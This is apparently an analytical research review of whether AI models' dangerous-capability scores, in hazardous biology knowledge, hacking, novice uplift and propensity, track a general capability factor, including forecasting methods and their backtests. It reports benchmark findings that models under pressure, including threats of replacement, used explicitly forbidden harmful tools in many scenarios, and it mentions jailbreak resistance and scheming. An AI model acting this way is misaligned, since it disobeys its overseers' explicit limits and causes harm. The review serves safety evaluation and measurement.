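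Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* comes close to such a test. It contains 100 positions from a puzzle variant of a well-known game, which Epoch keeps secret so that developers can't prepare for it. But models may have seen plenty of ordinary play of the game, so a high correlation would be weaker evidence than one from an unfamiliar task. The correlation would also have to hold among models released around the same time.

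A developer could test this more directly by taking two copies of one model, training only one of them further on coding, and measuring both on biology.

The answer matters most for skills that nobody sets out to teach. In the deep world, a model gets better at guiding pathogen work as a side effect of general improvement, so a general score predicts that ability fairly well. In the contingent world, the model gets better at it only if its training includes that work or something close to it. A general score would then overstate the danger in fields that developers avoid and understate it in a field that one developer has pursued.

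### Model size as a common cause

Newer models also tend to be larger. Researchers can study the effect of size separately in open models, because their developers publish parameter counts. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of mostly reasoning problems. (Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure.) Size alone accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. Removing the effect of size lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

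Kearns argues that ordinary factor models fail to separate an AI model's size from its ability. One such factor model produced a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, and size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several abilities and those abilities determine scores along an S-shaped curve. It produced three factors instead of one dominant factor, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

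The thesis's own results weaken the argument that including size broke up the dominant factor. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and the curve alone broke up that factor, leaving three main factors with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size changed little. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 91.8%.

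Kearns's stronger test was prediction. For each of the 19 tasks in turn, Kearns estimated abilities from the other 18, learned how they related to the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining task, and predicted the top 20%. An evaluator faces the same kind of extrapolation when a new model is better than all earlier ones. These were the average squared errors:

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
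| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components, as Ruan and colleagues used them | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). One task, reconstructing someone's schedule, accounts for roughly 70% of the gap between the two averages. The result is only a promising sign that separating size from ability helps with unseen tasks. Both methods beat size alone by a much larger margin, so the shared factor, whatever it is, contains information about a model that its parameter count doesn't.

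Kearns calls the dominant factor illusory because it follows size. But increasing a model's size also makes it more capable, so several abilities could still cross their thresholds together as models grow. Whether to remove size from a correlation depends on what the evaluator knows. A developer knows its own model's size and wants to learn what a score adds to that. An outside evaluator often doesn't know the size, so a benchmark score that partly reflects it is still useful.

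### How few models there are

Many published correlations between benchmarks rest on ten or twenty models, which can make them unreliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether the behaviour was unsafe. Among the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Among twenty models, the correlation was 0.16.

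The audit also found an apparent trade-off that disappeared in a larger sample. Among seven models, those that did well on the same R-Judge measure tended to do badly on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Among eighteen models, the correlation was +0.02. Wang and colleagues then drew random sets of seven from the eighteen, and a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about what one would expect if the two scores were unrelated.

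These benchmarks mostly measure how a model behaves rather than whether it can do harm, so the low correlations in the larger samples aren't evidence that dangerous abilities are independent of general capability. The lesson about sample size applies to any benchmark.

With nine models, a correlation of 0.85 has a standard 95% interval of about 0.43 to 0.97, which excludes the later estimate of 0.16. Such intervals assume that each model is an independent draw from one population, but models from the same developer share data and methods, and evaluators often start with the models that are easiest to run. When Wang and colleagues left out one developer at a time, the correlation, which was +0.02 with all developers included, ranged from −0.22 to +0.39.

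The correlation also depends on how a benchmark is scored. Scoring R-Judge by average accuracy on harmless and unsafe records raised its correlation with MMLU in the same twenty models from 0.16 to 0.71.

Same-date correlations need even more data than pooled ones, because calculating them involves dividing by a small number, which magnifies errors. In the worked example, an error of 0.05 in the pooled correlation changed the same-date correlation by more than 0.25. In Krakauer's data, the correlation of 0.47 between school arithmetic and graduate-level science comes from 19 models, and its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.77. Narrowing that interval to 0.1 either side would take more than 200 models, over twice as many as have complete entries in Zhu's data.

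Comparing only models from the same period avoids the need to fit a trend, but it leaves even fewer models to compare. Krakauer split the history into four periods and found average correlations of 0.72, 0.90, 0.73 and 0.43. The paper's account of a general factor that rose and then fell is based on these averages. The last average, for models released from September 2024 onwards, comes from only four models, so chance alone could produce almost any correlation.

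## How closely dangerous-capability tests follow the shared factor

How closely a dangerous-capability test follows *g* depends mostly on the type of test. Scores on hazardous-knowledge questions follow it about as closely as ordinary benchmark scores do, while a model's willingness to do harm seems almost unrelated to it. Tests of hacking, research engineering and practical help to novices probably fall in between, but researchers have measured these abilities much less. Dangerous abilities may behave differently from ordinary ones because developers work on science, coding and mathematics at once to raise benchmark scores, but none advertises a model's skill with pathogens and some deliberately suppress it.

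Ordinary benchmarks also vary in how closely they follow *g*. When Epoch AI compared individual benchmarks with the ECI, the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96. A dangerous-capability test with a correlation of 0.6 would therefore follow the shared factor at least as closely as some ordinary benchmarks do.

### Questions about hazardous knowledge

The best-known test of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to stand in for knowledge an attacker would need. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely WMDP scores follow general capability in 26 chat models.

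They first gave each model a "capabilities score", its position on the first component of twelve ordinary benchmarks, including tests of medicine, mathematics and common sense. That component accounted for 70.8% of the variance. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark.

More capable models tended to answer more WMDP questions correctly in all three subjects, with correlations of 0.875 for biosecurity, 0.811 for chemical security and 0.860 for cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues published these correlations as negative because they reversed the WMDP scores, so that a higher score would mean a safer model on every benchmark.

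Pairs of ordinary benchmarks in the same study had an average correlation of 0.675, but WMDP's correlation with *g* can't be compared directly with that figure, because a combined score is less noisy than a single benchmark. A new benchmark that correlated at 0.675 with each of the twelve would correlate at about 0.81 with their average. By that standard, WMDP follows *g* about as closely as an ordinary benchmark does, or slightly more closely. This isn't very surprising, since WMDP resembles several of the twelve in format, and two of them, MMLU and MedQA, also cover biology or medicine.

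With 26 models, the 95% interval for the biosecurity correlation runs from about 0.74 to 0.94. The intervals for the other two subjects overlap it almost completely, so the study doesn't show that any one subject follows *g* more closely than the others.

The models also differed enormously in size, from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, which makes almost any two tests agree. Ren and colleagues could estimate the training compute (the total amount of calculation used in training) for 21 of the 26. Biosecurity knowledge correlated with compute at 0.911, which is higher than its correlation with the capabilities score. Among base models, the capabilities score correlated with compute at 0.965, and the link was similarly strong among chat models. Putting these figures into the partial correlation formula, with compute in place of release date, gives

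$$\frac{0.875 - 0.911 \times 0.965}{\sqrt{(1-0.911^2)(1-0.965^2)}} \approx -0.04$$

So once compute is known, the general score may have added almost no information about hazardous knowledge. This calculation is rough because the three correlations come from slightly different sets of models, and an error of 0.05 in the first would change the result by nearly 0.5. But it fits the earlier point about model size, that a general score is more useful to an outsider than to the developer, who already knows how much compute the model took.

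These results are also old. The most capable model in Ren and colleagues' published list of scores was Mixtral 8x22B, which is far weaker than current models.

### Virology and laboratory work

Newer biology tests include practical problems, such as working out why an experiment failed. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it tests for a precursor to the ability to help someone make a pathogen.

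Leading models now do well on such questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with its competitors on practical laboratory knowledge of dangerous human pathogens. Every model scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the reference score for human experts. The comparison with humans is inexact because each expert answered only questions in their own specialty.

Only one percentage point separated the top five models. On a test of 100 questions, each score would have a standard error of about five points, so the order of those five would mean very little. Their virology scores could show no correlation with a general index even if virology skill depended entirely on *g*. Measuring the correlation would require including weaker models or using a harder test that produces larger differences between the top models.

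Some researchers combine biology and general capability before examining either separately. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives each model a single capability score, the average of its results on general benchmarks and LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks. The average leaves out ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about laboratory protocols. This is a reasonable way to summarise a model, but it assumes that the two kinds of ability belong in one measure. Nobody appears to have published a correlation between a general index and scores on either ProtocolQA or the virology test for models released at about the same time.

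Better data exist for a more specialised biological skill, writing protein sequences. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested 32 language models on this skill and estimated how many of their sequences would be hazardous if someone made them. Models with higher rates of valid sequences also tended to have higher rates of hazardous ones, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Some of this correlation is probably built in, because the test filters sequences in stages and one that fails an early check can't count as hazardous later. Both measures are also biological, so a model's general capability might still be a poor guide to either.

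### Hacking and research engineering

Haznitrama and colleagues found a loading of 0.83 for Terminal-Bench, a benign proxy that offers the closest available estimate of the loading for hacking. Real attacks also require finding flaws in software and turning them into working exploits, and a long attack requires many such steps in a row.

Epoch AI has a separate index for these skills, the Cyber ECI. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 of them and fitted them together with the existing benchmarks to estimate how hard each one is. It then estimated each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. The difference between a model's Cyber ECI and its general ECI is a noisy estimate of the part of its capability specific to cybersecurity. Epoch doesn't give a correlation between the two indexes. Anyone who calculated one would have to adjust for release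 date, because both indexes are scaled to rise at the same pace.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber scores, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. It is hard to tell whether Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking or whether a jump in *g* put it ahead of the trend in everything. An early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and the released version was much stronger. Comparing the two versions on general benchmarks could help separate these explanations, but the early checkpoint has no general ECI.

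The same analysis suggests that hacking isn't a single ability. Most of the benchmarks behind the seven-month figure measure exploit development, turning a known flaw into a way to attack a program. There is much less evidence of a jump in finding flaws. Companies using Mythos Preview reported far more flaws than before, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, which is heavily checked and had already been scanned by other AI tools. A model can therefore be well ahead of the trend in one part of an attack and close to it in another.

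*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a related difference between short and long tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, matched the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it.

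DeepSeek's V4-Pro showed a larger difference between the short tasks and the simulated attack. It was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but on the attack it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading cyber model for its time. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. In the second case, the weakness would affect long tasks in every domain, including automated research.

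For research engineering, the available evidence compares trends over time. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain on its index corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, a model 10 points ahead of another could handle tasks about four times as long. But both measures can rise together even if the best general model in a given month isn't the best at research engineering. Researchers have also forecast scores on the hacking test Cybench and the research-engineering test RE-Bench from ordinary measures, but these forecasts can also succeed because the scores rise together over time.

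### How much models help people

Uplift is how much a model helps a person do something harmful, compared with what they could do without it. It comes closest to what biological thresholds are about, and it depends on the person as well as the model.

The two novice studies mentioned earlier gave quite different results. In the paper-based study, access to a model multiplied the odds of success by 4.7. For example, if 20% of people with only the internet had succeeded, 54% of those with the model would have. But the laboratory trial of 153 people found no significant effect.

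The trial found a smaller benefit in the laboratory than scores on virology questions would suggest. A test question states the problem clearly, but a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough for the model to diagnose it, and then carry out the advice by hand. A model that answers troubleshooting questions better than virologists do may therefore not get a novice past many of the usual problems. The models in the *Beam* comparison are also newer than those in the trial, so later models might help more.

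A trial of that size can miss a substantial effect. Suppose it had two equal groups and 5% of the people without a model succeeded. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the model raised that figure to about 19%, which is nearly what multiplying the odds by 4.7 would do. So the result is evidence against an effect in the laboratory as large as the one on paper, but the model could have doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it.

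Nobody has measured the correlation between uplift and *g*, and doing so would be very expensive because each model needs its own group of participants and yields only one data point. A trial of 20 models, with 75 people per model and a control group of the same size without a model, would need nearly 1,600 people. Most of the models would be out of date by the time the trial finished. A more practicaliteration would be to repeat the same trial every year or so with a much stronger model. That would show whether uplift rises with general capability over time, but it couldn't separate the effect of *g* from the effect of better biology training.

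### What a model tends to do

Tests of dangerous capability are meant to measure the most a model can do, whereas tests of propensity measure what it tends to do when it could do several things.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is designed to separate the two. A model gets a task and two tools that could each complete it, one safe and one harmful. The model is told clearly that it must not use the harmful tool and what damage that tool would cause. Whenever it tries the safe tool, it gets an error message that it can't fix. It then receives up to twelve messages of increasing pressure, such as a closer deadline or a threat to replace it. Its score is the percentage of scenarios in which it uses the harmful tool at any point. The benchmark combines 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, across hacking, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (a model copying itself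 or gaining resources without permission).

Both tools are simple to use, so the choice between them is a poor measure of ability. On average, models used the harmful tool in 46.9% of scenarios. The correlation between safety on this test and a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, was only about 0.10.

LMArena ratings are a rough measure of *g*. They correlated at 0.62 with the capabilities score in Ren and colleagues' data, so a correlation of 0.10 with the ratings might be nearer 0.16 with *g* itself. That is still weak, and the 0.10 estimate is very uncertain. If it came from 20 models, its 95% interval would run from about −0.36 to 0.52.

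Results for individual models are stronger evidence that propensity can vary separately from capability. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest propensity and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 79%, although both were among the leading models of 2025. The much smaller Qwen 3 8B used the harmful tool in about 58% of scenarios before any pressure was applied. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names but left their functions and warnings unchanged, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though its ability was the same in both conditions.

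Safe tools rarely fail every time, so these percentages don't predict how often models would cause harm in ordinary use. Failure to recognise harm doesn't explain why models choose it, because they described the harmful tools as unsafe more than 99% of the time when asked.

Ordinary safety benchmarks don't have a single shared factor either. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response curves to eight of them and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance, and three factors, which they labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. A single factor fitted badly, but the number of factors is uncertain because one version of parallel analysis supported three and another supported two.

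Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89 with each other. Their correlations with a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful were between −0.67 and −0.77. An average of all eight benchmarks would partly measure how often a model refuses requests in general.

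The study compares safety tests with each other rather than with general capability, so its evidence about *g* is indirect. Refusal strictness and truthfulness correlated at 0.01. If *g* were the only factor they shared, at least one of them would have a loading on *g* close to zero. Ren and colleagues found that truthfulness benchmarks mostly follow general capability, which suggests that refusal strictness has the near-zero loading.

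Refusal also changes easily. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a system prompt to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This raised the models' estimated scores on harmful requests by a median of 1.69 units, on a scale where the standard deviation across models is assumed to be about 1. That is enough to move an average model above roughly 95% of the others, with no change to its weights. Developers make similar changes when they train a model to refuse, and two developers with equally capable models can make very different decisions about that training.

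For these reasons, an evaluator can't infer propensity from ability, and inferring ability from behaviour can be just as misleading. Across the 32 models in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the refusal rate had almost no correlation with the rate of hazardous protein sequences (−0.05). Five models refused more than 90% of requests, and at most 1.1% of their sequences were hazardous. But among the other 27, models that refused more often also produced more hazardous sequences (a correlation of 0.47), because they were better at writing proteins and refused too inconsistently to offset that skill.

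The relationship between safety and capability also varies across safety tests. In Ren and colleagues' sample, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) had a correlation of −0.28 to −0.43 with general capability, so more capable models tended to be somewhat easier to jailbreak. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* similarly found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores on biology questions. A model with high general benchmark scores may be able to do more harm, but the scores are little help in predicting whether it will. Some risks require both the ability and the tendency to do harm. Apollo Research tests for one of these, scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

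### What pulls a domain away from the shared factor

Developers can lower a dangerous ability directly by removing material about it from the training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the Chinese developer Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks before training its new model. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

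Most of the improvement over the previous model survived filtering. Filtering lowered the score from 90.5% to 81%, which undid about a sixth of the improvement in percentage points. This understates the effect, because scores level off near 100%. On the S-shaped curve used in item response models, the same drop is equivalent to losing about 27% of the gain in ability.

Hacking ability rose a great deal even without the material that teaches it most directly, presumably because the test mostly requires general skill at coding and at working through long problems. This is useful evidence about the shared factor, and the setup resembles the experiment suggested earlier with two copies of one model. Some relevant material may also have slipped through the filter. The result comes from a single model and a single test, and filtering might work better for biology, where an attacker needs specific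 facts that general skill can't easily replace.

Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a method that lowered scores on WMDP while largely preserving general ability. A model treated this way would have a high *g* but an unusually low score for hazardous knowledge. If many developers used such methods, the correlations that Ren and colleagues found would weaken. But a lower score doesn't prove the knowledge is gone. The model may have only stopped revealing it when asked that kind of question, and further training might bring it back.

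A specialised biology model trained on DNA or protein sequences may be able to design a biological molecule but unable to answer a question in English. It can't take most of the benchmarks used to estimate *g*, so it isn't in the benchmark matrix. Every correlation above therefore leaves out the models most likely to have a large specific part in biology. A general language model might also learn to use one of these specialised models as a tool, and its biological ability could then jump while its general scores stayed the same.

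Models with downloadable weights may be another exception, because they seem to lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general capability. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (October 2026), Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best of them on the Cyber ECI, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. On the general ECI, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months since January 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis to calculate a lag of about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

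Other testers agree that open models are behind in hacking. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months. One end of that range is lower than Barry's, and the other is about the same.

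The extra two to four months may have little to do with hacking, because the estimates use different benchmarks, models and dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights weren't public when Barry's analysis appeared, and its developer had deliberately weakened its hacking skills.

Some benchmarks may also favour open models more than others do. Open-weight developers may train harder for well-known public tests, which would make their models look closer to the leaders on a general index than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared eight private benchmarks with nine public ones and found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on the private ones but only four to six on the public ones. Several of the cyber tests are private. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also gives a lag of about seven months on a test unrelated to hacking, which measures reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.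 The wider cyber lag could therefore reflect how open models do on any test their developers haven't prepared for.

### The measured correlations

In this table, "not measured" means there seems to be no published correlation with a general index. None of the figures is adjusted for release date.

| Domain | Measure | Correlation | Sample | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge | WMDP accuracy and capabilities score (Ren and colleagues) | 0.875 | 26 chat models, 2024 | Moderate: old models of very different sizes |
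| Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | Same | 0.860 | Same | Same |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | Same | 0.811 | Same | Same |
| Command-line work | Terminal-Bench loading on *g* (Haznitrama and colleagues) | 0.83 | 156 models, 2026 | Good for the benchmark, weaker as a guide to hacking |
| Hazardous protein sequences | Hazardous rate and valid rate (*A Blind Spot in Alignment*) | 0.82 | 32 models, 2026 | Moderate, but neither measure is general capability |
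| Virology and laboratory protocols | Practical questions and a general index | Not measured | | Leading models score too close together |
| Hacking agents | Cyber ECI and general ECI | Not measured | | Both indexes exist for many models |
| Research engineering | Agent tests and a general index at a fixed date | Not measured | | Only trends over time are available |
| Uplift to novices | Trial results and a general index | Not measured | | Each model needs its own group of people |
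| Resistance to jailbreaks | Three attack methods and capabilities score (Ren and colleagues) | −0.28 to −0.43 | 26 chat models, 2024 | Low: small sample and old models |
| Avoiding harmful tools under pressure | Safety score and LMArena rating (Sehwag and colleagues) | About 0.10 | Leading open and closed models, 2025 | Low: LMArena is a rough measure of *g* |
| Refusal, truthfulness and contextual harm | Three safety factors (Fonseca Rivera and colleagues) | Not measured | 134 models, 2026 | Good evidence that safety isn't one factor |

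## Predicting dangerous-capability scores from ordinary benchmarks

A correlation between tests is most useful to developers if it lets them predict dangerous-capability scores from inexpensive benchmarks. Researchers have made such forecasts for hacking and research engineering, and enough time has passed to compare one set with the scores models later got.

To predict a finished model's score on a hacking test from its ordinary benchmark scores, forecasters only need to know how the two are related. They must also estimate how fast general ability will grow if they want to predict when a future model will reach a given score. That estimate was probably the weaker part of the forecasts for early 2026.

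### The three equations of observational scaling

Researchers usually derive a scaling law by training one model design at several sizes and extending the trend, which is expensive and yields only a few data points. Ruan and colleagues instead used models that other people had already trained. Their method, which they call observational scaling, has three equations.

A few underlying abilities account for a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks:

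$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^\top S_m$$

$B_{i,m}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $i$, and $S_m$ is a short list of the model's abilities. $\gamma_i$ holds one weight per ability, and $\top$ means multiplying each ability by its weight and adding the results. Ruan and colleagues used the first three principal components as the abilities, so the first number in $S_m$ is close to $g$.

Within a family of models, each ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

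$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. $C_m$ is the compute for model $m$, $\theta_f$ is how efficiently family $f$ turns compute into ability, and $\nu_f$ is the family's starting level. Ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of ability within a family. For the first component, this linear relationship accounted for more than 90% of the variance within each family.

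The score on a harder task, $Y_m$, follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve in the same abilities:

$$Y_m \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta^\top S_m + \alpha)}}$$

The expression in the inner brackets is the log-odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. A score of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, a score of 90% to 2.2, and a score of 10% to −2.2.

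Developers differ in how much ability they get from their compute, so $\theta_f$ depends on the model family. The weights $\beta$ are the same for every family, because two models with the same abilities should do equally well on the harder task, whoever made them. A developer that trained its model specifically on hacking would break this assumption, because the model's hacking score would be higher than its ordinary benchmark scores predict.

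### One forecast from start to finish

Suppose the harder task is GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with the model writing out its reasoning before each answer. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models, none of which had used more training compute than Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta. They left GSM8K itself out of the ordinary benchmarks. Multiplying the two sets of weights together removes the components from the formula, which leaves one weight per benchmark. For Llama-2-70B, which used ten times as much compute as Llama-2-7B, the calculation is:

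| Benchmark | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 0.698 | 5.03 | 3.51 |
| ARC-C (common sense) | 0.673 | 2.04 | 1.37 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.873 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 0.837 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.449 | 1.75 | 0.79 |
| XWinograd (several languages) | 0.825 | −2.39 | −1.97 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.299 | 2.58 | 0.77 |
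| Constant | | | −4.77 |

The last column adds up to about 0.4, which corresponds to a score of 60%. The same formula gives 16% for Llama-2-7B. The benchmarks overlap so much that a low weight on one can offset a high weight on another, so the negative weight on XWinograd doesn't mean that knowing several languages makes a model worse at arithmetic.

A developer that hasn't yet trained the larger model can use the compute equation instead. For the Llama 2 family, the log-odds on this task are

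$$2.04 \times \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C}{10^{21}}\right) - 5.53$$

where $C$ is the number of calculations in training. Llama-2-70B took about $8.4 \times 10^{23}$, which gives 61%. The two answers should agree closely, since Ruan and colleagues derived the compute line from the same benchmark formula.

### The tests in 2024

At the time, researchers disagreed about whether some abilities were "emergent", meaning that they appear suddenly above a certain scale and nobody can predict them from smaller models. If a dangerous capability were emergent, testing weaker models would give no warning of it. Ruan and colleagues tested four tasks that others had labelled emergent: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

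All four followed smooth curves, some of them very steep. On three-digit subtraction, a tenfold increase in compute added 5.5 to the log-odds, enough to raise the score from 6% to 94%. The same increase in compute would raise the GSM8K score only from about 26% to 74%. With only a few models spaced widely in compute, the subtraction curve would look like a sudden jump.

The forecasts from benchmark scores had much lower squared errors on the held-out stronger models than those from training compute. Ruan and colleagues also varied how many of the strongest models they held out, from 5% to 60%, and benchmark scores gave much lower overall error in seven of eight set-ups. The forecast partly failed on another task, transcribing words into phonetic symbols, where it showed the rise but didn't match its shape.

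The test on agents was closer to what a safety team needs. Ruan and colleagues held out the best tenth of the models on two sets of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and fitted the curve to the rest. The curve predicted GPT-4's scores accurately, even though they were more than ten points higher than those of any model used in the fit. The programming benchmark had the largest weight in both formulas.

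However, the held-out tenth of models included only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. When Ruan and colleagues held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low, which is a worse error for a dangerous capability than forecasting too high.

A fairer test used models that didn't exist when Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024. By September they had collected 20 such models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model used to fit the formulas. The forecasts were reasonably accurate and again did better than forecasts based on compute. They were less accurate for GSM8K when models answered without writing out their reasoning.

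Forecasts from three components were generally more accurate than forecasts from one, so a model's specific abilities helped predict its scores beyond what its general level could. Twelve well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, so a developer could run an expensive hacking test on a dozen models and estimate the results for many others.

### Six routes to a forecast

Ruan and colleagues mostly predicted how existing models would do on tests they hadn't taken. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the best score that any model would reach by a future date. They compared six methods, each starting from either a model's release date or its training compute. Two methods predict the benchmark score directly, using an S-shaped curve. The other four first use a straight line to predict a measure of general ability, either the first principal component of other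 benchmarks or the model's LMArena rating, and then convert it into a benchmark score.

They tested the routes on 38 open models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They split the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each route to the oldest group and predicted the next one, then fitted it to the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on. In this expanding-window backtest, each prediction uses only earlier models, as a real forecast would. They measured error only on models that set a new best score for their date or compute.

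These are the root-mean-square errors, which are typical misses that give extra weight to large ones. An error of 0.1 is ten percentage points.

| Starting point | Straight to the score | Via the first component | Via LMArena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.197 |

Predicting the first component from release date, and then the score from that component, cut the error by about a third compared with predicting the score from the date alone. An intermediate measure can help because the curve from ability to score can be fitted to every model, including weak ones, while a curve from date to best score can be fitted only to the few models that set records. But having so few record-setters also makes the errors noisy, so the difference between errors of 0.082 and 0.095 means little.

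Pimpale and colleagues also tested the last step separately, on all the models, by giving the curve each model's true level of general ability. The error was 0.068 with the first component, 0.080 with the rating, 0.102 with compute and 0.146 with release date. A model's general score therefore predicted its performance on another benchmark much better than its release date did.

None of the six benchmarks in the backtest involved hacking or working as an agent. Some of the test periods were as short as two months, so the results are only weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

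### The forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues applied the method to three tests for AI agents. SWE-bench Verified, the benign one, consists of 500 real software problems that engineers have checked are solvable. Cybench has 40 challenges from hacking competitions. RE-Bench has research-engineering tasks in machine learning, and a score of 1 matches human experts.

The forecast used release date to predict a model's LMArena rating, then used that rating to predict its test score. This method had come second in the backtest, but nearly every leading model had a rating, while many lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate the first principal component.

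The paper gives two forecasts because elicitation made such a large difference. The low-elicitation forecast used runs of 17 models with plain tools (a command line, Python and a file editor) and a limit of 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this setup, while the best public system built on the same model solved 62%. The high-elicitation forecast added results from public leaderboards, where systems often use more computation and prompts written for the specific test.

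Anthropic's *System Cards* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) contain scores on two of the three tests, from just before and just after the target date.

| Test | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | 80.8% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% | 93% |

The high-elicitation forecasts were less accurate for Cybench, the hacking test, than for SWE-bench, and they erred in the more dangerous direction by underestimating the score. The Cybench forecast was 16 points too low even against the older model, while the SWE-bench forecast was about 6 points too high. The low-elicitation forecasts were 27 points too low on both tests, so they were no less accurate for hacking.

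The difference probably comes from elicitation more than from anything specific to hacking. Pimpale and colleagues noted that people had put far less effort into getting good results on Cybench than on SWE-bench. Their "high-elicitation" scores for Cybench were therefore not much higher than those from their own plain runs, which lowered the forecast. Other dangerous-capability tests may have the same problem, since fewer people compete on them than on popular coding benchmarks.

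Differences in how the tests were run could explain part of the Cybench gap, though probably not all of it. Anthropic gave its models standard hacking software in addition to a terminal and a code editor. For many of its dangerous-capability tests, it also used whichever version of the model scored highest during training. The Cybench scores are averages over single attempts, so repeated tries didn't inflate them.

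Anthropic skipped one of the 40 challenges for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.6. Counting every skipped challenge as a failure would lower the scores to 80% and 86%, still well above the forecast. In the later card, Anthropic also gives 79% for Opus 4.5, which would reduce the gap from 16 points to 13.

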